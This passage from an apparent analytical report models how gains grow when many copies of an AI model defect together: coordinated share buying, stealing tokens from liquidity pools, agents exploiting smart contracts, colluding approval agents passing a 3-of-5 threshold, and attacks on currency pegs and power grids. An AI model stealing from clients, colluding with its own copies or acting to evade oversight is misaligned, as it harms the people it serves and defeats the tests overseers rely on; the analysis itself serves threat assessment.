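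Identical copies could also coordinate without communicating. A copy that knows there are fifty of them, and expects the others to choose as it does, can work out that buying $1.25 million each is best for all. But it has to know how many copies there are. If each copy believes it is alone, it buys $62.5 million, and three such copies would together lose about $145,000 if the square-root law still held at 19% of daily volume.

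### Everyone selling at once

In the buy-back, the company pays a fixed price for every share, so the copies can sell without pushing the price down. If they had to sell in the market before the buy-back, perhaps because their employers had noticed the purchases, they would push the price back down. Suppose fifty copies have raised the price by 0.5% and paid an average of 0.33% more than the original price. Selling everything lowers the price by 0.5%, so they receive an average of 0.17% more than the original price. They lose about $104,000, as much as they had expected to gain. If the impact of their purchases has partly faded before they sell, they lose more.

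Something similar happened in August 2007 to a group of hedge funds that used statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others. Many of these funds had similar portfolios. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) examined data on hedge-fund returns and simulated a typical strategy. They concluded that one or more large portfolios had probably been sold in a hurry, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral. The price changes caused losses at funds with similar holdings, and the losses grew when some of these funds cut their own positions.

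Most of the selling happened from August 7 to 9, according to the version in the *Journal of Investment Management*, and prices largely reversed on August 10. Such a quick recovery would have been unlikely if the strategies had stopped working, so the paper attributes the losses mainly to the sudden sales. The funds could harm one another this way without any agreement, as long as they held similar portfolios and had a reason to sell in the same week.

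Depth can also shrink just when a group needs it. In a later study that used transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) concluded that some market makers had temporarily withdrawn their capital from August 8. A calculation based on normal trading volume, like the one for the fifty copies, would then underestimate the cost of getting out. Khandani and Lo inferred these events from prices and simulations because they couldn't see the funds' actual trades.

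### Pools with a hard cap

Some blockchain markets have no order book. Traders exchange tokens with a liquidity pool, a program that holds reserves of two assets and sets the price by a formula. In a constant-product pool, every trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged, apart from fees. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, someone who sells it a tokens receives

y × a / (x + a)

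The fraction a/(x + a) is always less than 1, so the seller can never receive all y dollars, however many tokens they bring.

Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, and each copy steals a million tokens from a client and sells them to the pool. One copy receives $909,000. Ten copies receive $5 million in total, compared with $9.1 million if the gains added up. A hundred receive $9.09 million in total, and a thousand receive $9.9 million. Splitting a sale makes no difference in this pool, because two sales of a million tokens bring in as much as one sale of two million.

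A plan can't raise these totals either, although the copies can use one to choose who sells first and gets the best price. If the group has stolen more tokens than the pool can absorb at a decent price, it would do better to sell some elsewhere. Other traders may also add dollars to the pool by buying the token when it becomes cheap there and reselling it in another market. The copies can then take those dollars too, but total withdrawals still can't exceed the original reserve plus whatever others pay in.

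The reserve also limits thefts that bypass the pricing formula. One copy that finds a flaw in the pool's code might empty the pool, but a thousand copies exploiting the same flaw could take no more than the $10 million it holds. The reserve doesn't limit what a group could make elsewhere by deliberately moving the pool's price.

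## What happens when many instances go after the same target?

Some targets yield a gain only once, such as a pool that one instance can empty, a single large transfer awaiting approval, or a flaw that the owner fixes as soon as someone uses it. After one instance succeeds, the others add nothing by succeeding too, so the group's gain depends on the chance that at least one succeeds.

### One prize, many attempts

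If each of n instances succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the prize is $500,000 and p is 2%. The stand-alone gain is then $10,000, as in the case of the thousand firms.

| Instances | Chance that at least one succeeds | V(n) | n × V(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
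| 10 | 18% | $91,500 | $100,000 |
| 50 | 64% | $318,000 | $500,000 |
| 200 | 98% | $491,000 | $2 million |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | $500,000 | $10 million |

Adding up what each instance would gain alone gives one whole prize for fifty instances and four for two hundred, but there is only one prize to take. The fiftieth instance adds about $3,700 to the combined gain, and the two hundredth adds about $180.

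Gains stay close to additive while n is much smaller than 1/p. Suppose another target holds $100 million and each instance has a 0.01% chance of getting it. V(1) is again $10,000, but a thousand instances now have a 9.5% chance of success and an expected gain of $9.5 million, 19 times as much as from the first target. Because both targets have the same stand-alone gain, a tester would have to estimate the prize and the probability separately to tell them apart, and measuring a 0.01% chance would take tens of thousands of trials.

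Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) distinguishes three ways individual efforts combine into a shared result. Under summation they add up, as the padded invoices would if nobody raised a general alarm. In a best-shot case only the most successful effort counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the city and a second adds nothing. In a weakest-link case the poorest effort decides the result. If each landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the dike, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch.

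When copies try to steal a one-off prize, only one has to succeed (a best-shot case), but all of them have to go unnoticed to keep the attempt secret (a weakest-link case), because one careless copy can give the others away. If each of fifty copies independently has a 2% chance of attracting attention, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

### Copies that fail alike

The table assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all fifty copies succeed or fail together, they have the same 2% chance as one copy, and V(50) is still $10,000. If they try only five different approaches, and copies with the same approach succeed or fail together, the chance is 9.6%.

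Copies of one model tend to make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their version of the code the same name. When the researchers asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

Attempted thefts show the same pattern. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested agents on 36 smart contracts that real thieves had robbed. They ran six language models twice on each contract, and all twelve runs failed on ten contracts. If the runs had failed independently, at each model's average rate, we would expect all twelve to fail on fewer than one contract. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs. With two independent runs per contract at that rate,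 it would have succeeded at least once on about 28 contracts, but it did so on only 23.

This could happen even if the runs made different mistakes, because some contracts may be harder than others. But a group attacking one target is limited in the same way, since all its copies face the same difficulty. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of success against 4% of targets and no chance against the rest. One copy then succeeds 2% of the time on average, and adding copies can't raise the group's average success rate above 4%.

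### Rivals who spend the prize

So far, the attempts have cost nothing. If rivals can improve their chances by spending more on computing power, fees or bribes, competition uses up part of the prize. Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) introduced the standard model, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets their spending back. If the prize is W and all the rivals together spend X, a rival that spends x expects to make

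W × x/X − x

This is largest when W(X − x)/X² = 1. If n equal rivals all spend the same amount, then X = nx, so each spends W(n − 1)/n² and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize.

Two rivals competing for a $500,000 prize spend $250,000 between them, ten spend $450,000 and fifty spend $490,000. V(n) is what is left after these costs, so the fifty make $10,000 together, or $200 each. A lone instance could have taken the whole prize for almost nothing. In this contest, V(50) is therefore smaller than V(1), and anyone who controlled all fifty instances would send only one.

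Competition can use up even more of the prize's value if the highest spender always wins, instead of only having the best chance. Two equal rivals then spend, on average, as much in total as the prize is worth.

### Bidding wars between trading bots

Trading bots on blockchains have competed in much this way for real money. Many bots detect the same opportunity at the same moment, though most of this trading isn't defection.

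*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) recorded bots on the Ethereum blockchain competing for risk-free profits from mispriced orders. Only the first transaction to go through could collect the profit, and the miners who put transactions in order favoured those offering higher fees. In November 2018, someone mistakenly offered to buy a token at ten times its market price, which left about $267 for whoever acted first. Two bots competing for it made 85 fee bids in under 14 seconds.

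The winning bid, made after about five seconds, cost $5.13, and the loser paid about $1.50 for its failed transaction. Together they spent 2.5% of the prize. But both bots went on raising their bids for more than eight seconds, and the winner's last bid would have cost about $296, more than the trade brought in. The share of the prize they spent therefore depended largely on when a miner took one of the bids.

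Across 138,948 such trades, the winner kept a median of 65% of the revenue, not counting the cost of failed bids. Most of the trades had only one bidder. In contested trades, winners still kept most of the revenue on average, though some made nothing. Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots were cooperating without any agreement, at the miners' expense.

Ethereum has since moved much of this bidding into auctions. Bots pay specialist builders to include their trades in a block, and builders pay the validators, who replaced miners in 2022, to publish it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these markets, reports that soon after the change, validators kept about 90% of the profits they split with builders. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) cites research showing that when many bots find similar opportunities, most of the value goes to the validator.

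Sarenche and Liu also show that, in their model of the current winner-take-all auction, a bot gains nothing by submitting copies of its own bid. If the auction shared the prize among bidders, copies could bring in extra shares. Their proposed alternative shares the prize only while the number of accepted bids stays within a cap. Above the cap, it pays out by a stricter rule and destroys the rest, which helps make copying unprofitable.

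Some bots still make a lot of money. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19 major bots extracted $233.8 million in 19 months, before paying builders, by exploiting price gaps between conventional crypto exchanges and blockchain ones. Three of the bots took about three quarters of that. Bots tied to one builder passed on most of their revenue and sometimes ran at a loss, while bots that worked with several builders kept more. Some of the builders with tied bots owned them, so they could profit even when their bots lost money.

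Tullock's fraction, (n − 1)/n, applies to equal rivals, but these bots differed in speed, capital and access to builders. Copies of one model with the same tools would be much closer to equal, so they could use up more of the prize competing for it, unless they also learned to hold back.

### What AI agents have taken from smart contracts

Researchers can measure what agents would steal from smart contracts by having the agents attack a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before a real theft. In these tests, a few contracts account for most of the money. The agents that Gervais and Zhou tested took $9.33 million from 26 contracts, and 92% of it came from one. On Anthropic's SCONE-bench, agents took up to $4.6 million from 19 contracts that had been robbed in reality after the models' training data ended. Two of those contracts accounted for 92% of the money, and the other 17 yielded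 an average of about $22,000 each.

Real thefts are just as uneven. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 539 thefts with a known profit. The median was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, because a single theft of $513 million made up nearly half the total. In Anthropic's data, the amount stolen seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held, and had almost no relation to the complexity of the contract's code.

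An extra instance therefore adds much only if it robs a valuable contract that the others would miss. In the tests by Gervais and Zhou, other models robbed three contracts that o3-pro did not, but these were worth only about $3,000 in total. A few runs of a strong model also took far more than many runs of weaker ones. Both of o3-pro's runs and one run of a second model robbed the contract worth $8.59 million, but none of the eight runs of the other four models did.

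Two agents can also have nearly the same success rate and take very different amounts. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 matched 44% and 43% of the original thieves' profit in the average case, but across the 200 cases the GPT-5.5 agent took $57.4 million and the GPT-5.4 agent took $25.3 million. The total also depends on which contracts are tested. The agent in *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts and took $116.2 million.

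Profit from a single contract soon stops growing. Huang and colleagues found that an agent typically makes nothing for many steps, then understands the flaw and takes almost everything within a few more. The scores exaggerate this levelling off because they are capped at the original thief's profit. The researchers also gave the agents a head start by telling them which part of the code was faulty.

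An agent can stop well short of taking everything a target holds. o3-pro took $8.59 million from a contract that lost $40.8 million to a real thief. On one SCONE-bench problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went after many contracts with the same flaw. When one copy stops early, it leaves something for the next. Better models would leave less, so their combined gains would level off after fewer copies.

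Later attempts also tend to add less than earlier ones. Across the six models that Gervais and Zhou tested, a second try at the same contract raised the success rate by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the third, fourth and fifth tries added 3.7, 5.1 and 2.8. Anthropic found that extra runs helped newer models less than they had helped models a year earlier, and thinks this is because newer models find the best attack in fewer attempts.

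Tests on old thefts may overstate what agents could take from contracts that nobody has robbed yet, because the models may have read about those thefts in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. Five agents tried each one in early 2026, and none made a profit, although the best agent identified 65% of the flaws. Models have improved since then. Huang and colleagues tested some newer models, giving them hints, and found that scores were only 2 to 6 points lower for thefts that happened after the models' training data ended.

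Searching also costs money, and each copy that searches the same places adds to the cost. Anthropic ran two agents, one using GPT-5 and one using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. If a second copy of GPT-5 had repeated the search and found the same flaws, the two copies together would have lost $3,258.

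Gervais and Zhou model a race in which one attacker and one defender scan every new contract and are equally likely to find a flaw first. If a scan costs $3 and one contract in a thousand has a flaw, the attacker breaks even when the average flaw is worth $6,000. With fifty equal rivals instead of two, the same formula gives a break-even value of $150,000. That is three times the median theft in Huang and colleagues' data but far below the mean, so a few very large thefts could support many searchers who mostly find nothing.

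### A flooded queue

Rivals can also block one another from reaching a target. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

That ratio overstates the harm, because agents that ask 30 times a second will be refused a huge number of times even if the system accepts every job it has room for. But the extra requests did not increase the system's capacity. As in Tullock's contest, each agent had a reason to do more because the others were doing more. Copies trying to push stolen money through one payment processor could end up competing in the same way, and a flood of requests would make them much easier to notice.

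### After the first theft

The first theft, or even a clumsy attempt, can alert defenders. Suppose each attempt on the $500,000 prize has a 2% chance of success and a separate 10% chance of setting off an alarm that closes the target. If the copies try one after another, the chance that any of them gets the prize before the alarm cannot exceed 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. Fifty copies are within 0.1 percentage points of that limit, so V(n) levels off at about $83,000 instead of $500,000.

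Late copies may also find that someone else has already exploited the target. Gervais and Zhou measured how long 19 flaws had existed before real thieves used them. They estimate that an agent starting as soon as a flaw appeared would have had a 14% to 47% chance, depending on the model, of producing a working attack before the thief struck. For an agent starting a week later, the chance would have been 6% to 21%.

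Outsiders also acted on both of the new flaws that Anthropic's agents found. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

Stolen goods can also lose value as supply grows. Selling many stolen shares or tokens pushes their price down, but information can lose its value even faster, because a buyer needs only one copy of a stolen customer list. A single instance with the list can charge whatever it is worth to the buyer, but if fifty instances have it, they can undercut one another until the price is close to zero.

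### When extra instances still help

The copies can defeat the alarm by acting at the same moment. If all fifty try for the $500,000 prize before anyone can respond, the group's chance of success rises from 17% back to 64%, provided that the attempts are independent and don't interfere with one another. The group still can't take more than one prize.

Extra instances can add even more if they choose different targets. Suppose fifty contracts hold $10,000 each, and each instance can empty any contract but has time for only one.

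| How the copies choose | Contracts emptied, on average | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| All pick the same one | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each picks at random | 32 | $318,000 |
| A plan gives each a different one | 50 | $500,000 |

The random case follows the same formula as the one-off prize, because each copy has a 2% chance of picking any given contract. Copies that reason alike could get the result in the first row even though there are enough contracts for all of them.

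Instances can spread out across a target without anyone assigning them places to look. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, the coordinating agents chose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Instances working for different firms might also spread out without planning to, because they have different information and can reach different systems. For much the same reason, Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments.

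## When does passing a threshold make the group's gain exceed the sum?

In the cases above, an instance acting alone could gain something, even if only a small chance at a prize. With some targets, a lone instance gains nothing. Suppose a company has five approval agents, all copies of one model, and releases a large payment only when three of them approve it. If only one or two copies approve a payment to an account that the copies control, they get nothing, but if three approve it, they get the full amount.

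Let k be the threshold, meaning the smallest number of instances that can succeed, and let W be the prize. The total gain is then

V(n) = 0 if n is less than k

V(n) = W if n is k or more

If k is at least 2, the stand-alone gain V(1) is zero, so the sum n × V(1) is zero for every n. This holds whether the payment W is $1 million or $1 billion, so W can't be inferred from the sum. Tests on one copy would also find no gain, as would tests on two if k is at least 3. Blockchains whose validators vote on each block have thresholds of this kind. The prize can also be control over an institution instead of money.

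The group gains nothing until the third copy joins, and then it gains the full payment. The fourth and fifth copies add nothing except a backup in case one of the others fails. To gain more, the copies need more targets. If a hundred companies have the same rule and each payment is worth $1.2 million, three hundred copies, three at each company, could take $120 million. That is $400,000 per copy, although no copy could have taken anything alone.

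### One currency peg and three sizes of reserve

Economists have studied thresholds most closely in attacks on fixed exchange rates. A central bank that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for foreign money at a set rate, which requires a reserve of foreign money. Speculators sell the currency to the bank at that rate. If the reserve runs out, the currency falls, and they can buy it back for less. The same arithmetic applies to defection, although speculators usually aren't breaking any commitment to the bank.

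*Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) models a crisis with two traders. Each holds 6 units of the local currency and can either keep them or sell them to the central bank. Selling costs a trader 1 unit. If the two together sell enough to exhaust the reserve, the bank gives up the peg and foreign money becomes worth 50% more, so a trader makes half a unit of profit on each unit of reserves bought. A trader who doesn't sell gets zero.

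| Bank's reserve | Payoff to a lone attacker | Payoff to each if both attack | Total if both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a reserve of 20, the traders can't win even together, because they have only 12 units between them. A trader who sold would lose the cost of selling, so both stay out.

Two traders can exhaust a reserve of 10, but one can't. When two act together, each buys 5 units of foreign money, makes 2.5 on them and pays the cost of 1, which leaves 1.5. A lone trader does best to stay out, so V(1) is zero and V(2) is 3, which means the gains compound.

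With a reserve of 6, either trader can break the peg alone. A lone attacker buys all 6 units, makes 3 and keeps 2 after costs. If both attack, they buy 3 units each and keep 0.5 each. Their total of 1 is less than twice the stand-alone gain, which is 4, so the gains saturate. The total is also less than the 2 a lone attacker keeps, because the second attacker pays a cost and adds nothing, so a planner would send only one.

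The three games differ only in the size of the reserve. For two traders with 6 units each, gains saturate if the reserve is 6 or less, compound if it is between 6 and 12, and vanish above 12. The outcome therefore depends on how large the target is compared with what one attacker can bring, so it can't be predicted from facts about the attackers alone.

A reserve of 20 is safe against two traders, but four have 24 units between them, enough to exhaust it. They would make 1.5 each, or 6 in total. If six attack, the total falls to 4, because the reserve is the same size and two more traders have to pay the cost of attacking. If ten attack, they make nothing. A coordinated group of ten would therefore have only four members attack.

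If each trader could borrow enough to sell 20 units, one trader could break the peg alone and make 9. A second would add nothing, so the gains would level off, and a test on one trader would reveal the danger. Four traders are needed because each is limited to 6 units. Limits on what each copy can do therefore raise the number of copies needed, which protects the target while there are few copies. They also mean that testing copies one at a time won't reveal the gain available to a group.

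### Who joins an attack

The game with a reserve of 10 has two stable outcomes. Either both traders attack or both stay out, because each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they hunt it together. Chamley (2012) describes a fixed exchange rate as an open invitation to a stag hunt, since speculators' combined funds far exceed the central bank's.

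A trader who attacks in this game gains 1.5 if the other also attacks and loses 1 if not, so attacking is profitable on average if the chance that the other attacks is above 40%. When the threshold is larger, traders need more confidence in each other. Four traders facing a reserve of 20 have the same two payoffs, but each needs all three of the others to attack. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 74% likely to attack for joining to be profitable on average. If success took fifty traders and the payoffs stayed the same, each of the others would have to be at least 98% likely to attack.

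Obstfeld's game can't predict which of the two outcomes will happen. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) models many small speculators facing a government that weighs the value of its peg against the cost of defending it. The paper divides currencies into three groups. An unstable currency falls even if nobody attacks it. A stable one would fall so little that an attack wouldn't cover its costs. A currency between these two is "ripe for attack", meaning it survives if few speculators sell and falls if enough do.

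If all the speculators know exactly how strong a currency is, one that is ripe for attack may either fall or survive. Morris and Shin show that if each speculator instead has a slightly different estimate, every currency weaker than a single cutoff falls and every stronger one survives.

This happens because small errors in their estimates make speculators unsure what the others believe. Suppose a currency falls even without an attack if its strength is below 20, and each estimate can be off by up to 1. A speculator whose estimate is above 21 knows that the currency is not that weak. But another speculator's estimate could be 2 lower, so a speculator needs an estimate above 23 to know that everyone else knows this too, and one above 25 to know that everyone knows that everyone knows it. However strong the currency is, speculators can't be sure of this at every further level. They may therefore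 attack a currency they all believe is sound because they worry about what the others believe about one another.

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) calculates the cutoff in a simpler version. Let θ be the share of the speculators' money that must join an attack for the peg to fall, and t the cost of attacking as a fraction of the profit from a successful attack. If all the speculators are small, the peg falls whenever θ is below 1 − t.

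We can see why from a speculator whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. Speculators with lower estimates will attack, and this one thinks their share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. The chance that it is at least θ is therefore 1 − θ. Attacking breaks even when that chance equals the cost t, so 1 − θ = t.

In Obstfeld's game with a reserve of 10, the cost is 1 and the profit before costs is 2.5, so t is 40%. At that cost, small speculators bring down any peg that takes 60% of their money or less to break. A peg that takes 70% survives, even though they would profit if they all attacked. A single trader with all the money and a precise estimate would not depend on anyone else attacking, and so would attack almost any peg that could fall.

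### One large trader among many small ones

"Does One Soros Make a Difference?", by Corsetti and colleagues, models a currency attack in which one trader controls a large share of the money and small traders hold the rest. The title refers to George Soros, the financier whom Malaysia's prime minister blamed during the Asian crisis of 1997. In the model, the large trader makes a currency peg more likely to collapse, mainly because the small traders attack more readily when they know that such a trader is in the market.

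An earlier version by Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2001) gives formulas for two extreme cases, in which everyone has good information but one side's is far better. With t at 40%, the formulas give these cutoffs for θ, below which the peg falls.

| Large trader's share of the money | Large trader far better informed | Small traders far better informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 72% | 60% |
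| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% | 87% |

A badly informed trader with 30% of the money doesn't change the cutoff, because the small traders can't predict its choice well enough to rely on it. If the same trader is much better informed, the cutoff rises to 72%.

The effect is greater if the large trader attacks first and the others can see it. They can then infer what it believes about the peg, and they know it has joined the attack. If the large trader's information is precise enough, the peg falls in almost every case where a joint attack could break it. A group too small to reach a threshold may therefore succeed by drawing in outsiders, though it would have to share the gain with them.

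Evidence from real markets is less clear. Corsetti and colleagues report that a study group of the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of regulators, couldn't agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role in the Asian crisis. An earlier study by the International Monetary Fund found that hedge funds had moved later than other investors. Other research found that large traders' positions helped predict how much exchange rates would fluctuate, but it found no consistent evidence that their trades were successful.

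### Attackers who expect one another to act alike

Morris and Shin suggest that the small errors in their model may come from traders interpreting the same news slightly differently, but copies of one AI model that read the same news with the same instructions would interpret it almost identically. Without the errors, the theory again allows two outcomes, in which either all the copies attack or none do.

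A copy that expects the others to choose as it does only has to compare the payoff if all attack with the payoff if none do, so it attacks whenever a joint attack would pay. The copies then behave like a single trader who holds all the money. At a cost of 40%, they could break pegs that take 60% to 100% of the money to break, which small speculators deciding separately would not attack.

Not every copy would reason this way. One that treats the others' choices as already settled, and expects them to stay out, should stay out too. But once the copies expect an attack, none of them has a reason to desert, because a copy that abandons a successful attack loses its 1.5. The plan therefore needs no enforcement, unlike the buy-back, where each copy could make more by buying beyond its share.

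Real copies would rarely control all the money. If they act as one and hold half of it, they resemble the large trader in the third row of the table. Corsetti and colleagues note that one can think of the large trader as a coalition of small ones who pool their money and information. Copies that did the same would belong in the better-informed column. If they can't pool what they know, their advantage would be smaller. They would also have to know roughly how many copies there are and how many it takes to succeed. If a copy wrongly believes that enough others will attack too, it attacks alone and loses.

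A group of copies can pass a threshold because they are similar, even if no copy thinks about the others. In the earlier example, each of a thousand instances has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year. Suppose a $100 million prize requires fifty of them to defect at the same time.

| | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defectors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least fifty | Practically zero | 1% |
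| Expected gain in a year | Practically zero | $1 million |

With a threshold, correlation raises the average loss as well as making the worst years worse, whereas it left the average unchanged when gains simply added up. Even a shared trigger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making every copy defect would bring the expected gain to about $100,000 a year. Correlation had the opposite effect when any single success could win a one-off prize, because copies that failed alike did worse than independent ones.

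Correlation doesn't always help the attackers. If each of 120 copies has a 50% chance of joining and the threshold is 50, independent copies reach it about 97% of the time, while copies that all make the same choice reach it only half the time. Correlation helps when the group would otherwise usually fall short. A shared flaw in how the approval agents read invoices could be enough, because they only need to give the same answer to the same request.

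Public information can lead such a group to attack or to hold back. Morris and Shin recommend prominent announcements by the authorities, because these let everyone know what everyone else has heard. They suggest that the $40 billion American rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of its size. But when a currency peg is vulnerable, attackers can also use a public signal to decide when to act.

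### Sterling in 1992

The best-known attack of this kind forced Britain out of the European exchange-rate mechanism (ERM). Members had to keep their currencies within set bands, in practice against the German mark. Sterling could move 6% either way. Danielsson (2013), in *Currency Crisis Models*, traces the trouble to German reunification. Germany spent heavily on its east, and its central bank raised interest rates to restrain inflation. Other members had to keep their own rates high to stay in their bands, even though Britain was in a recession with unemployment above 10%.

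On the morning of September 16, 1992, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% to make holding pounds more attractive. It then announced a rise to 15%, which never took effect. Neither step stopped the selling, and sterling left the ERM that evening. Danielsson puts Britain's eventual loss at £3.3 billion. The Italian lira then left too. In August 1993, the remaining members widened their bands from 2.25% to 15% either way, which Danielsson calls basically a free float.

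The threshold in this case wasn't just the size of the Bank's reserve. A government can give up a peg while it still has foreign money, if defending it hurts the economy too much. Danielsson sets out a model by Copeland (2000) in which the expectation of a devaluation raises that cost, because investors demand higher interest rates to hold the currency. The government loses

(ψ × overvaluation)² if investors expect it to defend the peg

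((ψ + η) × overvaluation)² if they expect it to give up

Here ψ measures the harm from an overvalued currency and η the added harm from higher interest rates. Giving up the peg causes a fixed political harm, Q. Suppose the overvaluation is 10, ψ is 1, η is 0.5 and Q is 150. If investors expect the government to defend the peg, defending it causes a harm of 100, so the government does. If they expect a devaluation, defending the peg causes a harm of 225, so the government gives it up. One small investor can't change what the rest expect, but enough of them selling at once can bring about the devaluation they expect.

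The timing fits a threshold. Morris and Shin cite research suggesting that for at least two years before the 1992 crisis, concerted selling could have forced governments in the ERM to abandon their pegs. Commentators blamed the crisis on uncertainty over the Maastricht treaty and remarks by the German central bank. In the theory, such news can set off an attack even if investors learn nothing about the economy from it, because it changes what they expect of one another.

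A simpler explanation is that sterling had already become weak enough to fall without much help. Danielsson points out that most attacks come after a country's economy has weakened, and that the members with the weakest economies were the first to face attacks and the first to leave. In that case, the speculators would have been closer to Obstfeld's game with a reserve of 6, in which they compete for a prize that any one of them could have won. The £3.3 billion can't settle this, because it measures what Britain lost and is little guide to what each speculator could have made if the others had stayed out.

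### Many devices on one power grid

Power grids have physical thresholds. Supply and demand must match at every moment, so operators keep reserve capacity to cover sudden gaps. In continental Europe, that reserve is sized for the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. A single household appliance or rooftop solar system makes no noticeable difference, but a very large number changing their demand or output together could exceed the reserve.

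*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated someone taking control of many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise in demand started a chain of failures that disconnected 263 power lines and cut off 86% of the load. In a much smaller test grid, it took a 30% rise to shut down all the generators. The threshold depended on how close each grid already was to its limits.

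Solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for use on the grid, raise the same problem on the supply side. The security company Forescout estimated in *SUN:DOWN* (2025) that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 gigawatts of solar capacity, less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 gigawatts, to push Europe's grid frequency from its normal 50 hertz down to 49. At 49 hertz, the grid automatically disconnects some customers to rebalance supply and demand.

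These disconnections are unpleasant for customers, but they protect against a general blackout. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argue that protections of this kind would contain most attacks through appliances. They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, including how its protective equipment responds as failures spread. Attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but the protections let it withstand a wide variety of them without a system-wide blackout.

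Grid protections replace one large jump in damage with several smaller ones. A group that passes the first threshold may black out a few districts and still be far from the next threshold. The simulations assume particular grids and operating conditions, and a grid already short of reserves could fail sooner.

The number of AI instances needed to cause a blackout depends on how many devices each one controls. If every instance manages one home, the threshold might be hundreds of thousands of instances. If one instance manages the devices of a whole region, it might pass the threshold alone, and further instances would add little, as in Obstfeld's game with the smallest reserve. A blackout could do enormous harm, but the defectors' gain, V(n), would stay at zero unless they could collect a ransom or had bet on its effects beforehand.

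## Can coordinated trading create the gain it collects?

In the buy-back example, fifty copies collect a price difference that existed before they traded, and their own buying uses it up. A group might instead try to create the price difference by pushing a price up. Buying shares and selling them again usually won't make money, because the sale pushes the price back down. But if the group also holds options, or something else whose value follows the share price, it can profit overall while losing money on the shares, and its gains then compound.

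### Why buying and then selling usually loses money

A round trip is a series of trades that leaves a trader with as many shares as at the start. If it makes money on average because of how the trades move the price, economists call it price manipulation. Schneider and Lillo (2017), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, take these definitions from Huberman and Stanzl (2004), who asked what kinds of market impact would rule out such profits. Permanent impact rules them out only if it is proportional to the size of the trade.

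Suppose a trade of x shares permanently moves the price by √x cents. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by a cent each time, or $1 in total, and pays an average of about 50 cents above the starting price. Selling all 100 in one order lowers the price by only 10 cents, so each share sells for at least 90 cents above the starting price. The trader makes about $40 and can start again. If price changes were proportional to trade size, the sale would lower the price by the full $1 and the profit would disappear.

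Real impact does follow a square root, but of the total amount bought, however many pieces the trader splits it into. It also fades. Gatheral (2010) found a condition for this case. Suppose trading at speed v moves the price in proportion to v^δ, and the effect shrinks with time t in proportion to t^(−γ). Buying an amount Q at a steady speed over a period T then raises the price in proportion to

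Q^δ × T^(1 − γ − δ)

If γ + δ is less than 1, the power of T is positive, so slow trading moves the price further than fast trading. A trader could buy slowly, pushing the price up a long way, and then sell quickly before it fell much. Ruling this out requires γ + δ ≥ 1. With a square root, δ is ½, so γ must be at least ½.

When γ is ½, T drops out of the formula and only order size matters, which is close to what Bouchaud and colleagues describe in real markets. Real markets may therefore be near the edge of the range in which manipulation becomes possible. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that manipulation is impossible, since Schneider and Lillo cite research that found profitable round trips in some models that satisfy it.

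*A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (Itkin, 2026) presents a model in which round trips always cost money on average, and the price impact of medium-sized orders grows with the square root of their size. When an order pushes the price away from where it would otherwise be, other traders step in against it, and they trade more as the gap widens. The average cost of a round trip has two parts, neither of which can be negative. One grows with the square of any gap left at the end, and the other is what the trader loses to those who stepped in.

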